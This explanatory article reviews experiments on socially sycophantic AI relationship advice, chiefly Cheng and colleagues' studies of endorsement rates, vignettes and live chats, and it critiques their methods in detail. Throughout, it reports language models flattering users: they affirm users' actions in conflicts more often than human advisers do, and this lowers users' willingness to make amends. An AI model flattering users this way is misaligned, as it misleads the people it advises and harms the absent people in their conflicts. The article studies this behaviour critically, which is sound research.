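# Effects of validating AI advice on users' conduct in their relationships

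## What is validating AI advice, and what would count as an effect on a relationship?

Validating AI advice is advice in which a chatbot tells the person asking that they acted well, or that what they plan to do is fine. When someone describes a fight with a partner, a friend or a sister, the chatbot has only that person's account, and a validating reply takes their side. Researchers call validation *social sycophancy* when it goes further than the case warrants. In experiments, they test whether people who get such replies become more certain that they were right, whether they become less willing to apologize, and whether they want to return to the same adviser.

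Many people ask chatbots for this kind of help. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which 12% of American teenagers and over 20% of young adults turn to chatbots for personal support. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites the Singles in America survey, in which nearly half of the respondents under 30 had sought relationship advice from AI.

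### Agreeing with a claim, siding with a person

In AI research, sycophancy first meant something narrower. In an example from *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025), a user writes that 18 − 12 = 5 and the model agrees. A popular definition, which *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) credits to Sharma and colleagues, is the tendency to give responses that match the user's beliefs over truthful ones. Researchers apply it by comparing the reply with both the user's claim and the truth, so it only works for questions that have a true answer, such as a sum that anyone can check.

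Quarrels rarely have a correct answer against which to check the user's claim, so *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) bases its definition on how a reply treats the user. It uses the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "face", the self-image a person wants to keep up in front of others, and defines social sycophancy as excessive preservation of the user's face. A later paper by Cheng and colleagues, published in *Science* in March 2026, describes it more plainly as affirming the user's actions, perspectives and self-image. Affirming the user can conflict with agreeing with their claim. If someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the AI replies "You did what's right for you", the reply contradicts the user's statement but still takes their side.

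Excessive affirmation is hard to identify, because telling people they were right is not a fault if they were right. Any measurement of social sycophancy therefore needs an outside standard for how much affirmation a case deserves. This is usually the verdict of a crowd of strangers, and any flaws in the standard carry over into the measurement.

Experts also disagree about what counts as sycophancy. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, asked 106 experts to rate 24 model behaviors from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). About 94% of the experts agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem, but their ratings of the behaviors agreed only weakly (a reliability of 0.18, where 1 would be full agreement). On average, they rated shifting to match the user's stance in an interpersonal conflict as sycophantic (1.34) and deferential language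 as close to neutral (0.21).

### One quarrel, five replies

The invented quarrel in this paragraph and the five invented replies below help distinguish the ways a chatbot might respond. Nora had agreed to have dinner with her partner Ilan's parents on a Friday. An hour beforehand, worn out after a bad week at work, she texted him that she was staying at home. Ilan went alone, came back angry and said she had humiliated him. They have barely spoken for two days. Nora describes this to a chatbot and asks whether she was in the wrong.

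| Kind of reply | What Nora reads | Position on what she did |
|---|---|---|
| Sympathy only | "That sounds like a miserable end to a hard week. Two days of silence at home must hurt." | None |
| Affirming | "You did nothing wrong. You were exhausted, you were honest about it, and staying home was the right call." | She was right |
| Neutral | "You badly needed rest. Ilan had to explain your absence to his parents. Some people would accept a late cancellation after a week like that, and others would expect you to go anyway." | Several views, no side taken |
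| Challenging | "You knew on Thursday how tired you were, so why tell him an hour before? And is his anger really about the dinner, or about hearing so late?" | Doubts and counterarguments, not necessarily a verdict |
| Disapproving | "You were in the wrong. You had promised, and you left Ilan to make your excuses. Being tired doesn't change that." | She was wrong |

In most experiments, the "sycophantic" condition gives people the affirming reply. Cheng and colleagues compare it with the disapproving reply, which they call "nonsycophantic", though that name suggests something like the neutral one. If Nora feels more in the right after an affirming reply than after a disapproving one, the affirmation may have made her feel more in the right, the disapproval may have made her feel less so, or both. For this reason, Ibrahim and colleagues compare affirming with neutral replies, and add challenging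 ones in two of their five studies.

Neutral replies are hard to produce. Cheng and colleagues left them out after finding that readers often took them as implicit approval. Ibrahim and colleagues added a second step to remove leftover validating language from each draft reply.

Sympathy is the other disputed case. Cheng, Yu and colleagues count emotional validation without critique as one of five face-preserving behaviors. They separate it from moral endorsement, which means clearing a user whom human judges found at fault. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which politeness, warmth and fitting empathy are not sycophantic on their own. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) gives a practical reason to prefer the stricter definition. The researchers rewrote human comments to sound more receptive while keeping their conclusions, and the scores on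 common sycophancy measures rose. A reply that kindly told Nora she was wrong could therefore score as sycophantic. Unlike the affirming reply, sympathy by itself doesn't settle whether she owes Ilan an apology.

### How often models affirm

In Study 1 of the *Science* paper, Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models on three collections of text:

- 3,027 open-ended requests for personal advice, each with a human answer to compare against.
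- 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and other users vote on whether the poster was at fault. The researchers used only posts whose authors the forum had found in the wrong.
- 6,560 statements of problematic actions, such as pretending to have sent documents or pasting a supervisor's signature onto a form.

For the advice requests and the problematic actions, another model sorted the replies. The *action endorsement rate* is the number of replies that explicitly affirm the action, divided by the number that either explicitly affirm it or explicitly decline to affirm it. For the forum posts, the researchers made each model choose between the forum's two verdicts.

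On average, the models cleared the poster in 51% of the forum cases and endorsed 47% of the problematic actions. The human figure for the forum posts is 0% only because of how the researchers picked the posts. The 51% therefore measures disagreement with one forum's voters, who have their own norms, although Cheng and colleagues report that the result held up against judgments from paid online workers. It also doesn't show whether a model is lenient in general or favors whoever is writing. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) tests this more directly by giving the model the same conflict from each party's point of view, using 1,000 matched pairs. If a model clears Nora when she describes the dinner and Ilan when he does, its verdict depends on who is writing rather than on what happened.

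The study's most widely repeated claim is that AI affirms users "49% more often than humans". This is a difference in percentage points, so reading it as a relative increase understates the result. On the advice requests, where the paper's text gives the figure as 48%, human advisers affirmed the asker's action 39% of the time. A relative increase of that size would put the models' rate at about 58%. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, the preprint of the study (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), lists rates for individual models that range from 77% to 94%, with a mean of about 87%. That mean is 48 percentage points above the human rate, or roughly 2.2 times as high.

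In another respect, these rates overstate how often the models validate users, because they cover only replies that took a clear stand. The researchers set aside replies that were neutral or merely implied approval, because human annotators could not reliably tell the two apart. That removed between 57% and 86% of each model's answers to the advice requests. By the preprint's counts, about 19% of all GPT-4o's answers to these requests endorsed the asker's action outright, compared with 39% for GPT-5 and 12% for the human advisers. Two of the smaller models, Mistral-7B and Qwen, did not do so meaningfully more often than humans. So most of the models affirmed users more than people did, and when they took a side it was nearly always the user's, but far fewer than nine in ten of their replies told the user "you were right".

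Cheng and colleagues ran these tests between March and August 2025 on models that are now out of date, such as GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Studies from autumn 2026 use their successors. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* uses GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, and *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) uses GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, among others, on 20 real conflicts. The percentages from Study 1 describe how the 2025 systems responded to fixed test sets, not how often people with real relationship troubles get an affirming reply.

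### From a belief to the person who was not in the chat

Suppose Nora gets the affirming reply. For it to affect her relationship, several things would normally have to happen in order.

1. Her belief changes. She becomes surer that she was right to stay at home. Researchers capture this by asking people to rate how right or wrong their behavior was, which gives their *perceived rightness*.
2. Her intention changes. She feels less need to apologize, to ring his parents, or to give more notice next time. Cheng and colleagues measure this *repair intention* by averaging three items: that one should apologize, that one should do something to make things better, and that one should change something about oneself so that it does not happen again.
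3. Her conduct changes. The apology she would have made on Sunday never comes. To know this, somebody has to observe what she does or at least ask her afterwards.
4. Ilan's experience changes. He feels dismissed, or he is relieved that nobody brings it up again, or he notices nothing. Ilan is the *absent person*, the one whom the user describes and who takes no part in the conversation. Nobody can learn what it was like for him from a questionnaire that Nora fills in.

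Each link needs its own evidence, because a change at one step may not lead to a change at the next. People who feel entirely in the right sometimes apologize anyway to end a silence, while others fully intend to apologize but put it off until it no longer seems worth doing. An apology can also fail to help, and Ilan may have got over the dinner by Sunday without one. A large shift in belief could therefore have very little effect on him, though the effect could also grow if the two of them are already close to breaking up.

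An affirming reply may also raise Nora's trust in the chatbot and her *return intention*, her stated willingness to use it again. She may then take her next quarrel to the same chatbot, and the effects could add up.

All of these effects are differences, so measuring them requires a comparison. Nora would have judged her own conduct and acted on that judgment even without a chatbot. A *no-advice control*, a group that has no AI conversation, shows what she would have thought and done. A fall in repair intention is also not necessarily harmful. If Ilan had told Nora about the dinner only that afternoon, an apology from her might be bad for the relationship.

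### How to read the experiments

Studies of validating AI advice repeatedly use two designs. In a *vignette experiment*, participants imagine being someone like Nora in a written scenario and read a reply to it. Researchers can give everyone in a group the same text, but participants have nothing at stake. In a *live-chat experiment*, participants discuss a matter from their own lives with an AI system in real time. The stakes are real, but every conversation is different.

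Both rely on *random assignment*, meaning that chance decides who gets which reply. The groups then contain about equal numbers of stubborn people, anxious people and people who were in the wrong, so a later difference between the groups comes from the replies or from luck. Without random assignment, a researcher who found that users of affirming chatbots apologize less could not rule out that people who dislike apologizing choose such chatbots.

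*Preregistration* means filing the hypotheses and the planned analysis before collecting the data. It stops researchers from measuring twenty outcomes and reporting only the two that showed an effect, but it does not make a questionnaire a better measure of behavior.

Most outcomes are ratings on a scale from 1 to 7. Suppose 200 people imagine being Nora. Half read the affirming reply and half the disapproving one, and perceived rightness averages 5 in the first group and 4 in the second (these numbers are also invented). A paper may call that a 25% increase, but the percentage depends on where the scale starts. If the same seven boxes were numbered from 0 to 6, the same answers would give a 33% increase. The difference in points is the safer figure, and here it is one point out of a possible six.

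A *regression coefficient*, written as β or b, usually expresses the same thing. With only one variable, coded 0 for the disapproving reply and 1 for the affirming reply, the coefficient is the difference between the two averages, so β = 1. If researchers add other variables, such as age or which scenario a person read, the coefficient gives the difference between people who are alike in those respects. If the experiment also varies something else, such as whether the tone is warm or machine-like, the coefficient may apply to only one tone. The coefficient and the difference in averages reported in a paper can therefore differ slightly.

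A *confidence interval* (CI) gives the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. "95%" means that if the study were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. If individual ratings in the example typically lie about 1.5 points from their group's average (the standard deviation), a study of 200 people gives an interval of roughly 0.6 to 1.4. With 800 people, it narrows to roughly 0.8 to 1.2. When an interval includes zero, the data are compatible with no effect, but this is weaker than evidence that there is none.

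*Cohen's d* divides the difference between two groups by the standard deviation, so that results from different scales can be compared. A one-point difference with a standard deviation of 1.5 gives d = 0.67. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. At d = 0.2, a randomly chosen person from the higher group outscores a randomly chosen person from the lower group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ. These comparisons are only approximate, because the standard deviation is not always calculated from the same kind of data. For outcomes they measured repeatedly over weeks, Ibrahim and colleagues divide by the standard deviation of participants' averages across those weeks. Averages vary less than single answers do, so the same difference in points gives a somewhat larger d.

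## What happens when people read an affirming reply to an imagined conflict?

Cheng and colleagues ran two vignette experiments, with 804 participants in Study 2a and 801 in Study 2b. Participants imagined having caused a family quarrel and then read advice about it. In both studies, those who read the affirming reply rated themselves as more in the right and felt less need to make amends than those who read the disapproving one. These differences are large, but their interpretation depends a good deal on how the researchers chose the stories, wrote the verdicts and collected the ratings, which they asked for minutes later.

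### Four family quarrels

The stories come from r/AmITheAsshole, the Reddit forum also used for part of Study 1. Cheng and colleagues picked four posts whose writers were in the wrong according to the top comment but not in the wrong according to GPT-4o. They corrected the grammar and shortened the text but kept the content.

- A couple expecting a baby share the news at a family Christmas, three weeks after a sister-in-law's miscarriage.
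- A mother and her 16-year-old daughter are staying with the mother's sister. The sister texts the girl to make dinner and gets angry when she refuses, and the mother then calls the sister delusional.
- A 15-year-old tells her cousins that her mom bought her a phone. She means her aunt, and she explains to her mother that the aunt is the one who actually raised her.
- Someone who has married into great wealth gives a cousin's teenage daughter a Cartier ring and a designer purse. The girl's mother, who had spent less, is furious.

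All four conflicts are between relatives rather than partners or friends. Some also require a lot of imagination. The participants were American adults with a mean age of about 38, and they could be randomly assigned to imagine being a 15-year-old girl or a person who spends $15,000 on Christmas for each of three children.

The researchers used GPT-4o's original answer to each post as the affirming reply. They had GPT-4o write the disapproving reply in the same style, using the arguments of the human comment that had found the poster at fault. They replaced the forum's abbreviations with plain verdicts such as "You are in the wrong". GPT-4o also rewrote both replies in the tone of a close friend, which made four replies to each story and 16 in all.

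In one of the stories participants read, the poster's wife is six weeks pregnant, and the family is spending Christmas at the house of the poster's brother, whose wife has just miscarried. The poster quietly tells their parents about the pregnancy. The siblings grow suspicious because the poster's wife isn't drinking and gets sick, so the poster tells them too and asks them to keep it secret. The brother tells his wife anyway, and she cries for the rest of Christmas.

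The machine-like version of the affirming reply opens with "You're not in the wrong." It calls sharing such news natural, credits the poster with considering the sister-in-law's loss, and ends by saying there is no reason to feel guilty. The disapproving reply opens with "You are in the wrong." It says that six weeks is early for an announcement, that the poster made this one in the home of a woman who had just lost a pregnancy, and that the poster could have told the parents privately at a better time. It adds that such insensitivity probably helps explain why the sister-in-law isn't close to the poster's family, but the story says only that she isn't close to "her family", apparently her own relatives.

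So the two groups read different reasons as well as different verdicts. A person who reads that the setting made the announcement worse may decide they were wrong because that is a good point, but the other group never reads it. The difference between the groups combines the effects of the verdict and the arguments, and the design does not separate them.

### What participants did and what they rated

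For Study 2a, Cheng and colleagues recruited 832 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and dropped 28 who failed an attention check. Participants received $2.50 for the survey, which took about 12 minutes. Each participant read one story, imagined being the person who posted it, and read one reply. They had to go through it paragraph by paragraph and could not copy or paste.

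Before rating themselves, participants described how they might feel and act after reading the reply. They then wrote at least two sentences to the other person in the story, "explaining why you are in the right or in the wrong". Arguing a position in their own words may have made them more committed to it by the time they gave their ratings.

Perceived rightness was participants' answer to a single question about how right or wrong their behavior in the situation had been, on a scale from 1 to 7. Repair intention was their average agreement with the three statements about apologizing, making things better and changing oneself, which the researchers took from earlier work on shame. All three begin with "I should", as in "I should apologize for what happened", so they measure what participants think they owe the other person rather than what they plan to do. They also overlap with the rightness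 question, because people who think they did nothing wrong have little reason to agree that they should apologize. The fall in repair intention is therefore only partly a separate finding.

### How large the effects were

The table shows results from both studies. The coefficients and reported percentages come from the *Science* article. The group averages are calculated from the differences and percentages in that article, and the last column is an estimate.

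| Outcome | Study | Affirming minus disapproving, in points (95% CI) | Average after disapproving → affirming reply | Reported change | Cohen's d, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived rightness | 2a | 2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | 3.3 → 5.3 | +62% | 1.3 |
| Perceived rightness | 2b | 1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | 3.6 → 5.1 | +43% | 0.9 |
| Repair intention | 2a | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) | 5.2 → 3.7 | −28% | −0.8 |
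| Repair intention | 2b | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) | 4.9 → 3.9 | −21% | −0.6 |

The averages are easier to interpret than the percentages. On a scale with a midpoint of 4, participants who read a disapproving reply leaned on average towards thinking they had been wrong, while those who read an affirming reply leaned towards thinking they had been right. The first group agreed fairly clearly, on average, that they should make amends. The second group was roughly neutral, so on the whole they did not reject the idea of apologizing.

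The reported percentages depend on the scale starting at 1 and on the direction of scoring. In Study 2a, perceived rightness rose by 62%, but the same answers would give a rise of about 89% if the scale started at 0. If the researchers had instead scored how wrong participants felt, the result would have been a 43% fall.

Percentages also make the two outcomes look further apart than they are. In Study 2a, the percentage difference between groups was more than twice as large for rightness (62%) as for repair (28%), but the difference in points was only about one and a half times as large (2.07 and 1.34). The percentages are further apart because they are relative to the disapproving group's scores, which were low on rightness and high on repair.

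Cohen's d doesn't depend on where the scale starts, and it can be estimated from the published figures. In their preprint, Cheng and colleagues give a standard error of about 0.16 for the rightness effect in Study 2a. With some 200 people in each of the four groups, this implies that individual ratings typically lay about 1.6 points from their group's average. Dividing the effect of 2.07 points by 1.6 gives a d of roughly 1.3, which is large by the usual conventions. If we picked one reader of the affirming reply and one reader of the disapproving reply at random, the first would report higher perceived rightness about four times in five. The same calculation from the confidence intervals of Study 2b gives a d of 0.9 for rightness and 0.6 for repair intention. With a d of 0.6, the reader of the disapproving reply would report the stronger intention to repair about two times in three.

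Several checks suggest that the effects are real. All four differences held up after a correction for testing many outcomes at once. Cheng and colleagues reran the analysis with a model that treats the seven answers as ordered categories rather than equally spaced numbers, and reached the same conclusions. Adding age, gender, personality and experience with AI to the Study 2a analysis barely changed the estimates.

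The exact size of the effects is less certain. Study 2b reused the machine-like texts from Study 2a with almost the same procedure, and its effects were about a quarter smaller. The confidence intervals also apply only to how other people would respond to these same four stories, so they leave out the uncertainty from having chosen these four rather than others.

Cheng and colleagues used the messages to the other person as an exploratory behavioral measure, which doesn't depend on a rating scale. They found that 50% of participants who had read an affirming reply still apologized or admitted fault in their message, compared with 75% of those who had read a disapproving one. However, nobody sent the messages, and the instructions asked participants to explain why they were right or wrong, so the messages partly reflect the same judgment as the ratings.

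### A friendlier tone, a human name on the advice

Part of the worry about chatbots is that they sound like friends, and their warm tone alone might sway people. Study 2a tested this with the close-friend versions of the replies, which open with phrases such as "Hey there". The disapproving one for the pregnancy story ends with reassurance and a heart.

Tone made little difference to how people judged themselves. Affirmation raised perceived rightness by 2.07 points when the replies were machine-like and by about 2.00 when they were warm. It lowered repair intention by 1.34 points with machine-like replies and by about 1.55 with warm ones. Cheng and colleagues conclude that changing the replies' style is unlikely to remedy these effects.

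That conclusion is a little stronger than the data support. The researchers had planned to detect effects as small as d = 0.1, but 804 people divided among four groups are too few for that, especially for an *interaction*, the extent to which one factor changes the effect of another. The preprint's interval for repair intention runs from −0.65 to 0.22, so a warm tone might deepen the fall in repair intention by as much as 0.65 points or soften it by as much as 0.22. The results do rule out that warmth accounts for most of the effect.

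They also don't separate sympathy from endorsement. Even the machine-like affirming reply to the pregnancy story calls the poster's wish to share the news understandable and says not to feel guilty. Both versions comfort readers and clear them of blame, and differ only in style. In a letter to *Science* in July 2026, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University raised questions about the study's methods. Cheng and colleagues replied that separating factors such as emotional validation and perceived authority is critical for designing interventions, and said that Study 2a had isolated sycophancy from a warm, friendly style. *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026) quotes the exchange. Study 2a did isolate sycophancy from style, but to isolate emotional validation it would have needed a reply that offers sympathy without a verdict, or one that clears the reader without sympathy.

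Tone did affect how people rated the adviser. In the preprint, Cheng and colleagues report that warmth reduced the affirming reply's advantage by 0.57 points on intention to use the adviser again and by 0.63 on moral trust, the belief that the adviser has integrity. The *Science* article gives 0.57 as the figure for moral trust, which looks like a mistake.

In Study 2b, which kept the machine-like texts, the researchers told some participants that another person had written the reply and others that an AI system had, although AI had generated every reply. The label didn't significantly affect perceived rightness or repair intention, nor did it significantly change affirmation's effect on either.

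Participants had noticed the label. Cheng and colleagues found that moral trust in the adviser was 1.09 points higher (95% CI 0.71 to 1.47), and trust in the adviser's competence 0.56 points higher, when participants were told that a person had written the reply. Yet they responded to the same affirming paragraph in much the same way whether it was attributed to an AI or to a stranger. This suggests that a notice reading "written by AI" would do little to protect users. It also means that Study 2b gives no sign that AI has a special power over how people judge themselves. Any difference between chatbots and human advisers would then have to come from elsewhere, such as how often each of them affirms.

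The human adviser in this comparison was anonymous and wrote like a chatbot. A friend who knows both sides of the family might be more or less persuasive. With about 200 people per group, the comparison also probably could not have detected a difference smaller than about half a point.

### Who responded more strongly

Cheng and colleagues report two *moderators* of the effect on participants' judgments, meaning characteristics that go with a larger or smaller effect. In Study 2b, the difference between the effects of affirming and disapproving replies on perceived rightness (β = 0.72) and repair intention (β = −0.52) was larger among participants who saw the adviser as more objective. In Study 2a, the effect on perceived rightness was larger among participants with more positive attitudes to AI (β = 0.30).

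In their answer to Meng, quoted by Simanaitis, the researchers read the objectivity result as evidence that "perceptions of objectivity make sycophancy more pernicious". Another explanation fits just as well. The experiment randomized which reply people got, but not how objective they found the adviser. They rated that themselves, presumably after reading the reply, and people tend to find an adviser fair when they agree with it. Participants convinced by the affirming reply would then call it objective and themselves right, while those convinced by the disapproving reply would call it objective and themselves wrong. The gap between the groups would be widest among people who gave high objectivity ratings, even if the appearance of objectivity had persuaded no one. To tell the explanations apart, an experiment would have to vary the appearance of objectivity at random, for instance by telling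 half of the participants that the adviser is impartial.

The attitude result has a milder form of the same weakness, because participants filled in the questionnaire about AI at the end of the survey, after an AI system had either cleared or blamed them. Cheng and colleagues also found a matching pattern for repair intention (−0.21), but it narrowly missed their significance cutoff (adjusted p = 0.0505, against a limit of 0.05). The contrast between this result and the one that passed therefore deserves little weight. In the live-chat experiment, the effect of attitudes on perceived rightness was not significant.

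Perceived objectivity and attitudes to AI moderated how participants judged themselves, but no trait was a significant moderator of their ratings of the adviser (response quality, trust and return intention) after correction. Cheng and colleagues are referring only to the adviser ratings when they write in the *Science* article that "no variables were significant as moderators". The sentence comes at the end of the part on trust and preference, and a reader who saw it on its own would take it to cover every outcome.

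The researchers also infer from their analyses of traits that almost anyone can be susceptible, but group averages can't support that conclusion. A two-point average shift could mean that everyone moved by two points, or that half the participants moved by four and the rest not at all. Each participant read only one reply, so the study can't show how far any individual moved. The failure to find more traits that moderated the effect is also weak evidence, because detecting moderators takes far larger samples than detecting the main effect.

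### What the vignettes can establish

Random assignment makes it safe to conclude that the content of the replies caused the difference in the answers. Using fixed texts also allowed the researchers to vary tone and source while keeping everything else the same.

The same control makes the task unlike ordinary advice. Participants read an explicit verdict on an act and then rated how right or wrong it was, but real replies are often less direct. Stanford University's (2026) account of the research reports that the models rarely wrote that the user was "right" and tended to use neutral, academic-sounding language. Asked about someone who had pretended to a girlfriend for two years to be unemployed, one model replied that the behavior seemed "to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship. Studies 2a and 2b cannot show whether such a sentence persuades readers less than "You're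 not in the wrong", or more because it gives them no verdict to dispute.

Participants also knew only one paragraph about the sister-in-law and had no view of their own conduct to defend. Any adviser's verdict should therefore influence them more than it would influence someone who has spent a week going over the evening. But they had no personal stake in being found innocent, and someone who wants to be found innocent might accept an affirming reply more eagerly. Researchers can't measure either effect with a vignette.

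The choice of stories also limits the results. Selecting posts on which GPT-4o and the forum disagreed is a reasonable way to study what happens when an AI system clears someone who was at fault. It reveals little about the effect of AI advice on an average quarrel, where the user may have been right or the model may have told them they were wrong. It also favors stories in which both sides have a case, since GPT-4o had to produce a defense of the poster. Opinions are probably easier to change in such stories than in a case of plain cruelty.

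It also relies on the forum having been right. These experiments used the top comment both to classify the poster as in the wrong and to supply the arguments for the disapproving reply. In a letter quoted by Simanaitis, Meng objects that highly rated online comments may not capture how people respond to one another in real life, where they flatter too. Cheng and colleagues answered that any single human baseline is imperfect and that theirs consists of outsiders with no stake in the conflict. Those are fair answers about how often models affirm, but they don't establish that an apology was due in each of these four stories. In the birthday story, the girl's father and aunt both tell her she owes none, and plenty of readers might agree with them. If the commenters were too harsh, the participants who felt less need to apologize judged the matter better.

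Participants may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted, which psychologists call a *demand effect*. The order of the tasks encourages this: a participant imagines being the poster, reads that the poster was wrong, explains to the other character why they were right or wrong, and then gives a rating on a scale from wrong to right. Someone playing the part conscientiously might report being persuaded by the advice even if they privately weren't. Each person saw only one reply and couldn't know that others were reading the opposite verdict, which makes the comparison harder to guess, but they could still have guessed that the reply was supposed to affect their answers.

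Participants may have partly complied with the verdict, which would produce moderate averages like the 3.3 and 5.3 observed. Pure compliance seems unlikely, because it would have put the averages near the ends of the scale, and few of the people cleared by the adviser would have apologized in their messages. Asking participants afterwards what they believed the study was about would help detect compliance, as would adding a group who read the verdict and then rate the poster as outsiders, without playing a role. Having people bring a conflict in which they were actually involved would reduce the role-playing more directly.

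## What happens when people discuss a real conflict of their own?

In Study 3, Cheng and colleagues had 800 people recall a conflict of their own and discuss it with a chatbot. People who talked to an affirming chatbot rated themselves more in the right than people who talked to a disapproving one, by about one point on the seven-point scale. Their repair intention was about half a point lower. Both differences are smaller than in the vignette experiments, but they are better evidence about ordinary use because participants were judging something they had really done to someone they knew.

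### Finding people with a suitable quarrel

The researchers recruited 1,713 people through Prolific and showed them up to four short examples of a conflict:

- Someone goes to an ex's art show without telling their partner, who finds this secretive.
- Someone tells a friend's crush that she likes him, because she is too shy to do it herself, and she gets angry.
- Someone wants to keep a party small and doesn't invite their sibling, who is hurt.
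- Someone talks a lot about a new relationship to a friend who is going through a breakup.

Only people who said they had experienced something "very similar" to at least one example could continue. That ruled out 881 people, just over half of those recruited, and another 32 failed an attention check. The remaining participants briefly described their own conflict, including their "side of the story", before the chat began.

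In the preprint, Cheng and colleagues say they wanted morally ambiguous conflicts, in which reasonable people could side with either party, and fairly minor ones, to avoid distressing anyone. So for the live chats in Study 3, unlike the vignettes, nobody independent judged what the participants had done. A participant who came away feeling more in the right may well have been in the right. Cheng and colleagues blur this difference when they report the results, because they describe the conflicts in both experiments as ones where the crowd had found the user to be wrong.

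The screening questions also favored people who had meant well. They covered, for example, choices that hurt someone "in a way you didn't intend" and attempts to support a friend that caused tension instead. Someone who had left a sister off the guest list out of spite would have had less reason to say that such a question described their experience.

### Two chatbots with opposite instructions

Each chat opened with "What can I help with?" and ran for eight rounds. Participants could take it in any direction, and the researchers encouraged them to give plenty of detail, argue and ask for a judgment.

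The two chatbots were both GPT-4o but had different *system prompts*, instructions that the model receives before the conversation and the user doesn't see. Cheng and colleagues instructed the affirming chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the disapproving one to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". They told both to stay polite and empathic. The researchers had therefore set the disapproving chatbot's verdict in advance, although The Star's *Seeking a sounding board?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, calls this chatbot "a more impartial model".

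The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* describes two sample chats about siblings. In one, the affirming chatbot approves of a participant's decision not to invite a sister and praises how the participant communicated. In the other, the disapproving chatbot says excluding a brother was unjustified and presses the participant to consider the brother's point of view.

The researchers also did not let either chatbot suggest an action unless the user asked about one, for example by writing "Should I apologize?" This makes the result on repair intention more informative, because participants who never asked were not repeating the chatbot's advice to apologize. It also makes the affirming chatbot less like a commercial one, which might tell a user she did nothing wrong and then offer to help her write a friendly message to her sister.

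To check whether the affirming chatbot was realistic, Cheng and colleagues gave the chat histories to the ordinary versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5 and had them write the next reply at each turn. Both models endorsed the users' actions at rates close to the affirming chatbot's and far from the disapproving one's. This is good evidence that the affirming chatbot was realistic, at least for 2025.

The check provides weaker evidence of how strongly these products affirm users. Neither model conducted a conversation from the start, and the experimental chatbot's earlier replies may have influenced what the models wrote next. The endorsement rate, as the researchers define it for Study 1, also excludes replies that take no clear stand. A chatbot that sides with the user in every reply could therefore get the same score as one that does so occasionally and is otherwise neutral. No participants talked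 to an unmodified product, so the experiment doesn't show how much one would have affected them.

### How large the effects were

After the chat, participants wrote their impression of the chatbot and answered the same questions about rightness and repair as in the vignette experiments. Perceived rightness was 1.03 points higher in the affirming group (95% CI 0.81 to 1.26), which Cheng and colleagues report as an increase of about 25%. Repair intention was 0.49 points lower (95% CI 0.22 to 0.75), a decrease of about 10%.

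The table compares the averages from all three experiments. Those for Study 3 are calculated from the published differences, percentages and regression results.

| Outcome | Study | After disapproval | After affirmation | Cohen's d, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived rightness | 2a (vignette) | 3.3 | 5.3 | 1.3 |
| Perceived rightness | 2b (vignette) | 3.6 | 5.1 | 0.9 |
| Perceived rightness | 3 (live chat) | 4.1 | 5.1 | 0.6 |
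| Repair intention | 2a (vignette) | 5.2 | 3.7 | −0.8 |
| Repair intention | 2b (vignette) | 4.9 | 3.9 | −0.6 |
| Repair intention | 3 (live chat) | 4.7 | 4.2 | −0.3 |

The effect on perceived rightness is still fairly large. If we picked one person from each group at random, the one who had talked to the affirming chatbot would rate themselves as more in the right about two times in three. The effect on repair intention is small. The person from the disapproving group would report the stronger intention about 57% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Even in the affirming group, the average repair intention was slightly above the midpoint, so people leaned towards making amends.

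The type of conflict mattered at least as much for repair intention as the type of chatbot. In the preprint's regression, people who had excluded someone scored 0.67 points higher on repair intention than people who had interfered in someone else's business. Controlling for the type of conflict barely changed the chatbot's effects, which were 1.05 points for rightness and −0.50 for repair intention. Age, personality and attitudes to AI also made little difference to these effects.

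The published procedure doesn't include a rating of rightness before the chat, so these ratings, like those in the vignettes, can't show how many people changed their minds.

The Star describes one man's chat about a fight with his partner over his talking to his ex-girlfriend. Early in the chat he admitted that his partner might be right and that he was downplaying her emotions. A few messages later he had decided that she was in the wrong and that her anger was a red flag. Cinoo Lee, one of the researchers, told the newspaper that some participants "were explicitly open" at the start. Harm from an affirming chatbot would look like this, but this is a single chat that somebody chose because it was striking. The researchers have not published the logs, for privacy reasons, and the newspaper gives no count of how many participants in each group moved in either direction.

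### Why the effects are smaller than in the vignettes

Perceived rightness after affirmation was nearly the same in all three experiments, between 5.1 and 5.3, but after disapproval it ranged from 3.3 in Study 2a to 4.1 in Study 3. This suggests that the effect on rightness shrank mainly because people discussing their own conduct accepted blame less readily than people playing a part. After eight rounds with a chatbot that treated their behavior as unacceptable, they rated their rightness, on average, at about the midpoint of the scale. For repair intention, the averages were closer together at both ends.

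The most obvious of several possible explanations for this pattern is that participants knew far more about their own conflicts than the chatbot did. Readers of the pregnancy vignette had only one paragraph to go on, but someone discussing a brother they have known for thirty years can think of reasons why the chatbot is wrong and tell it so in a live chat.

The quarrels were also in the past, and some may have been over. The published procedure lists no question about when the conflict happened or whether the two people had made up. Someone who apologized three years ago may disagree that they "should apologize" whatever the chatbot writes. Such answers would weaken the effect on repair intention more than the effect on rightness. The results are consistent with this, since the repair effect in Study 3 is a little over a third of its size in Study 2a, and the rightness effect is half. Individual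 repair ratings also varied more than in Study 2a (a standard deviation of roughly 1.9 points, against 1.6), which could be because the conflicts were at different stages or because they differed in seriousness.

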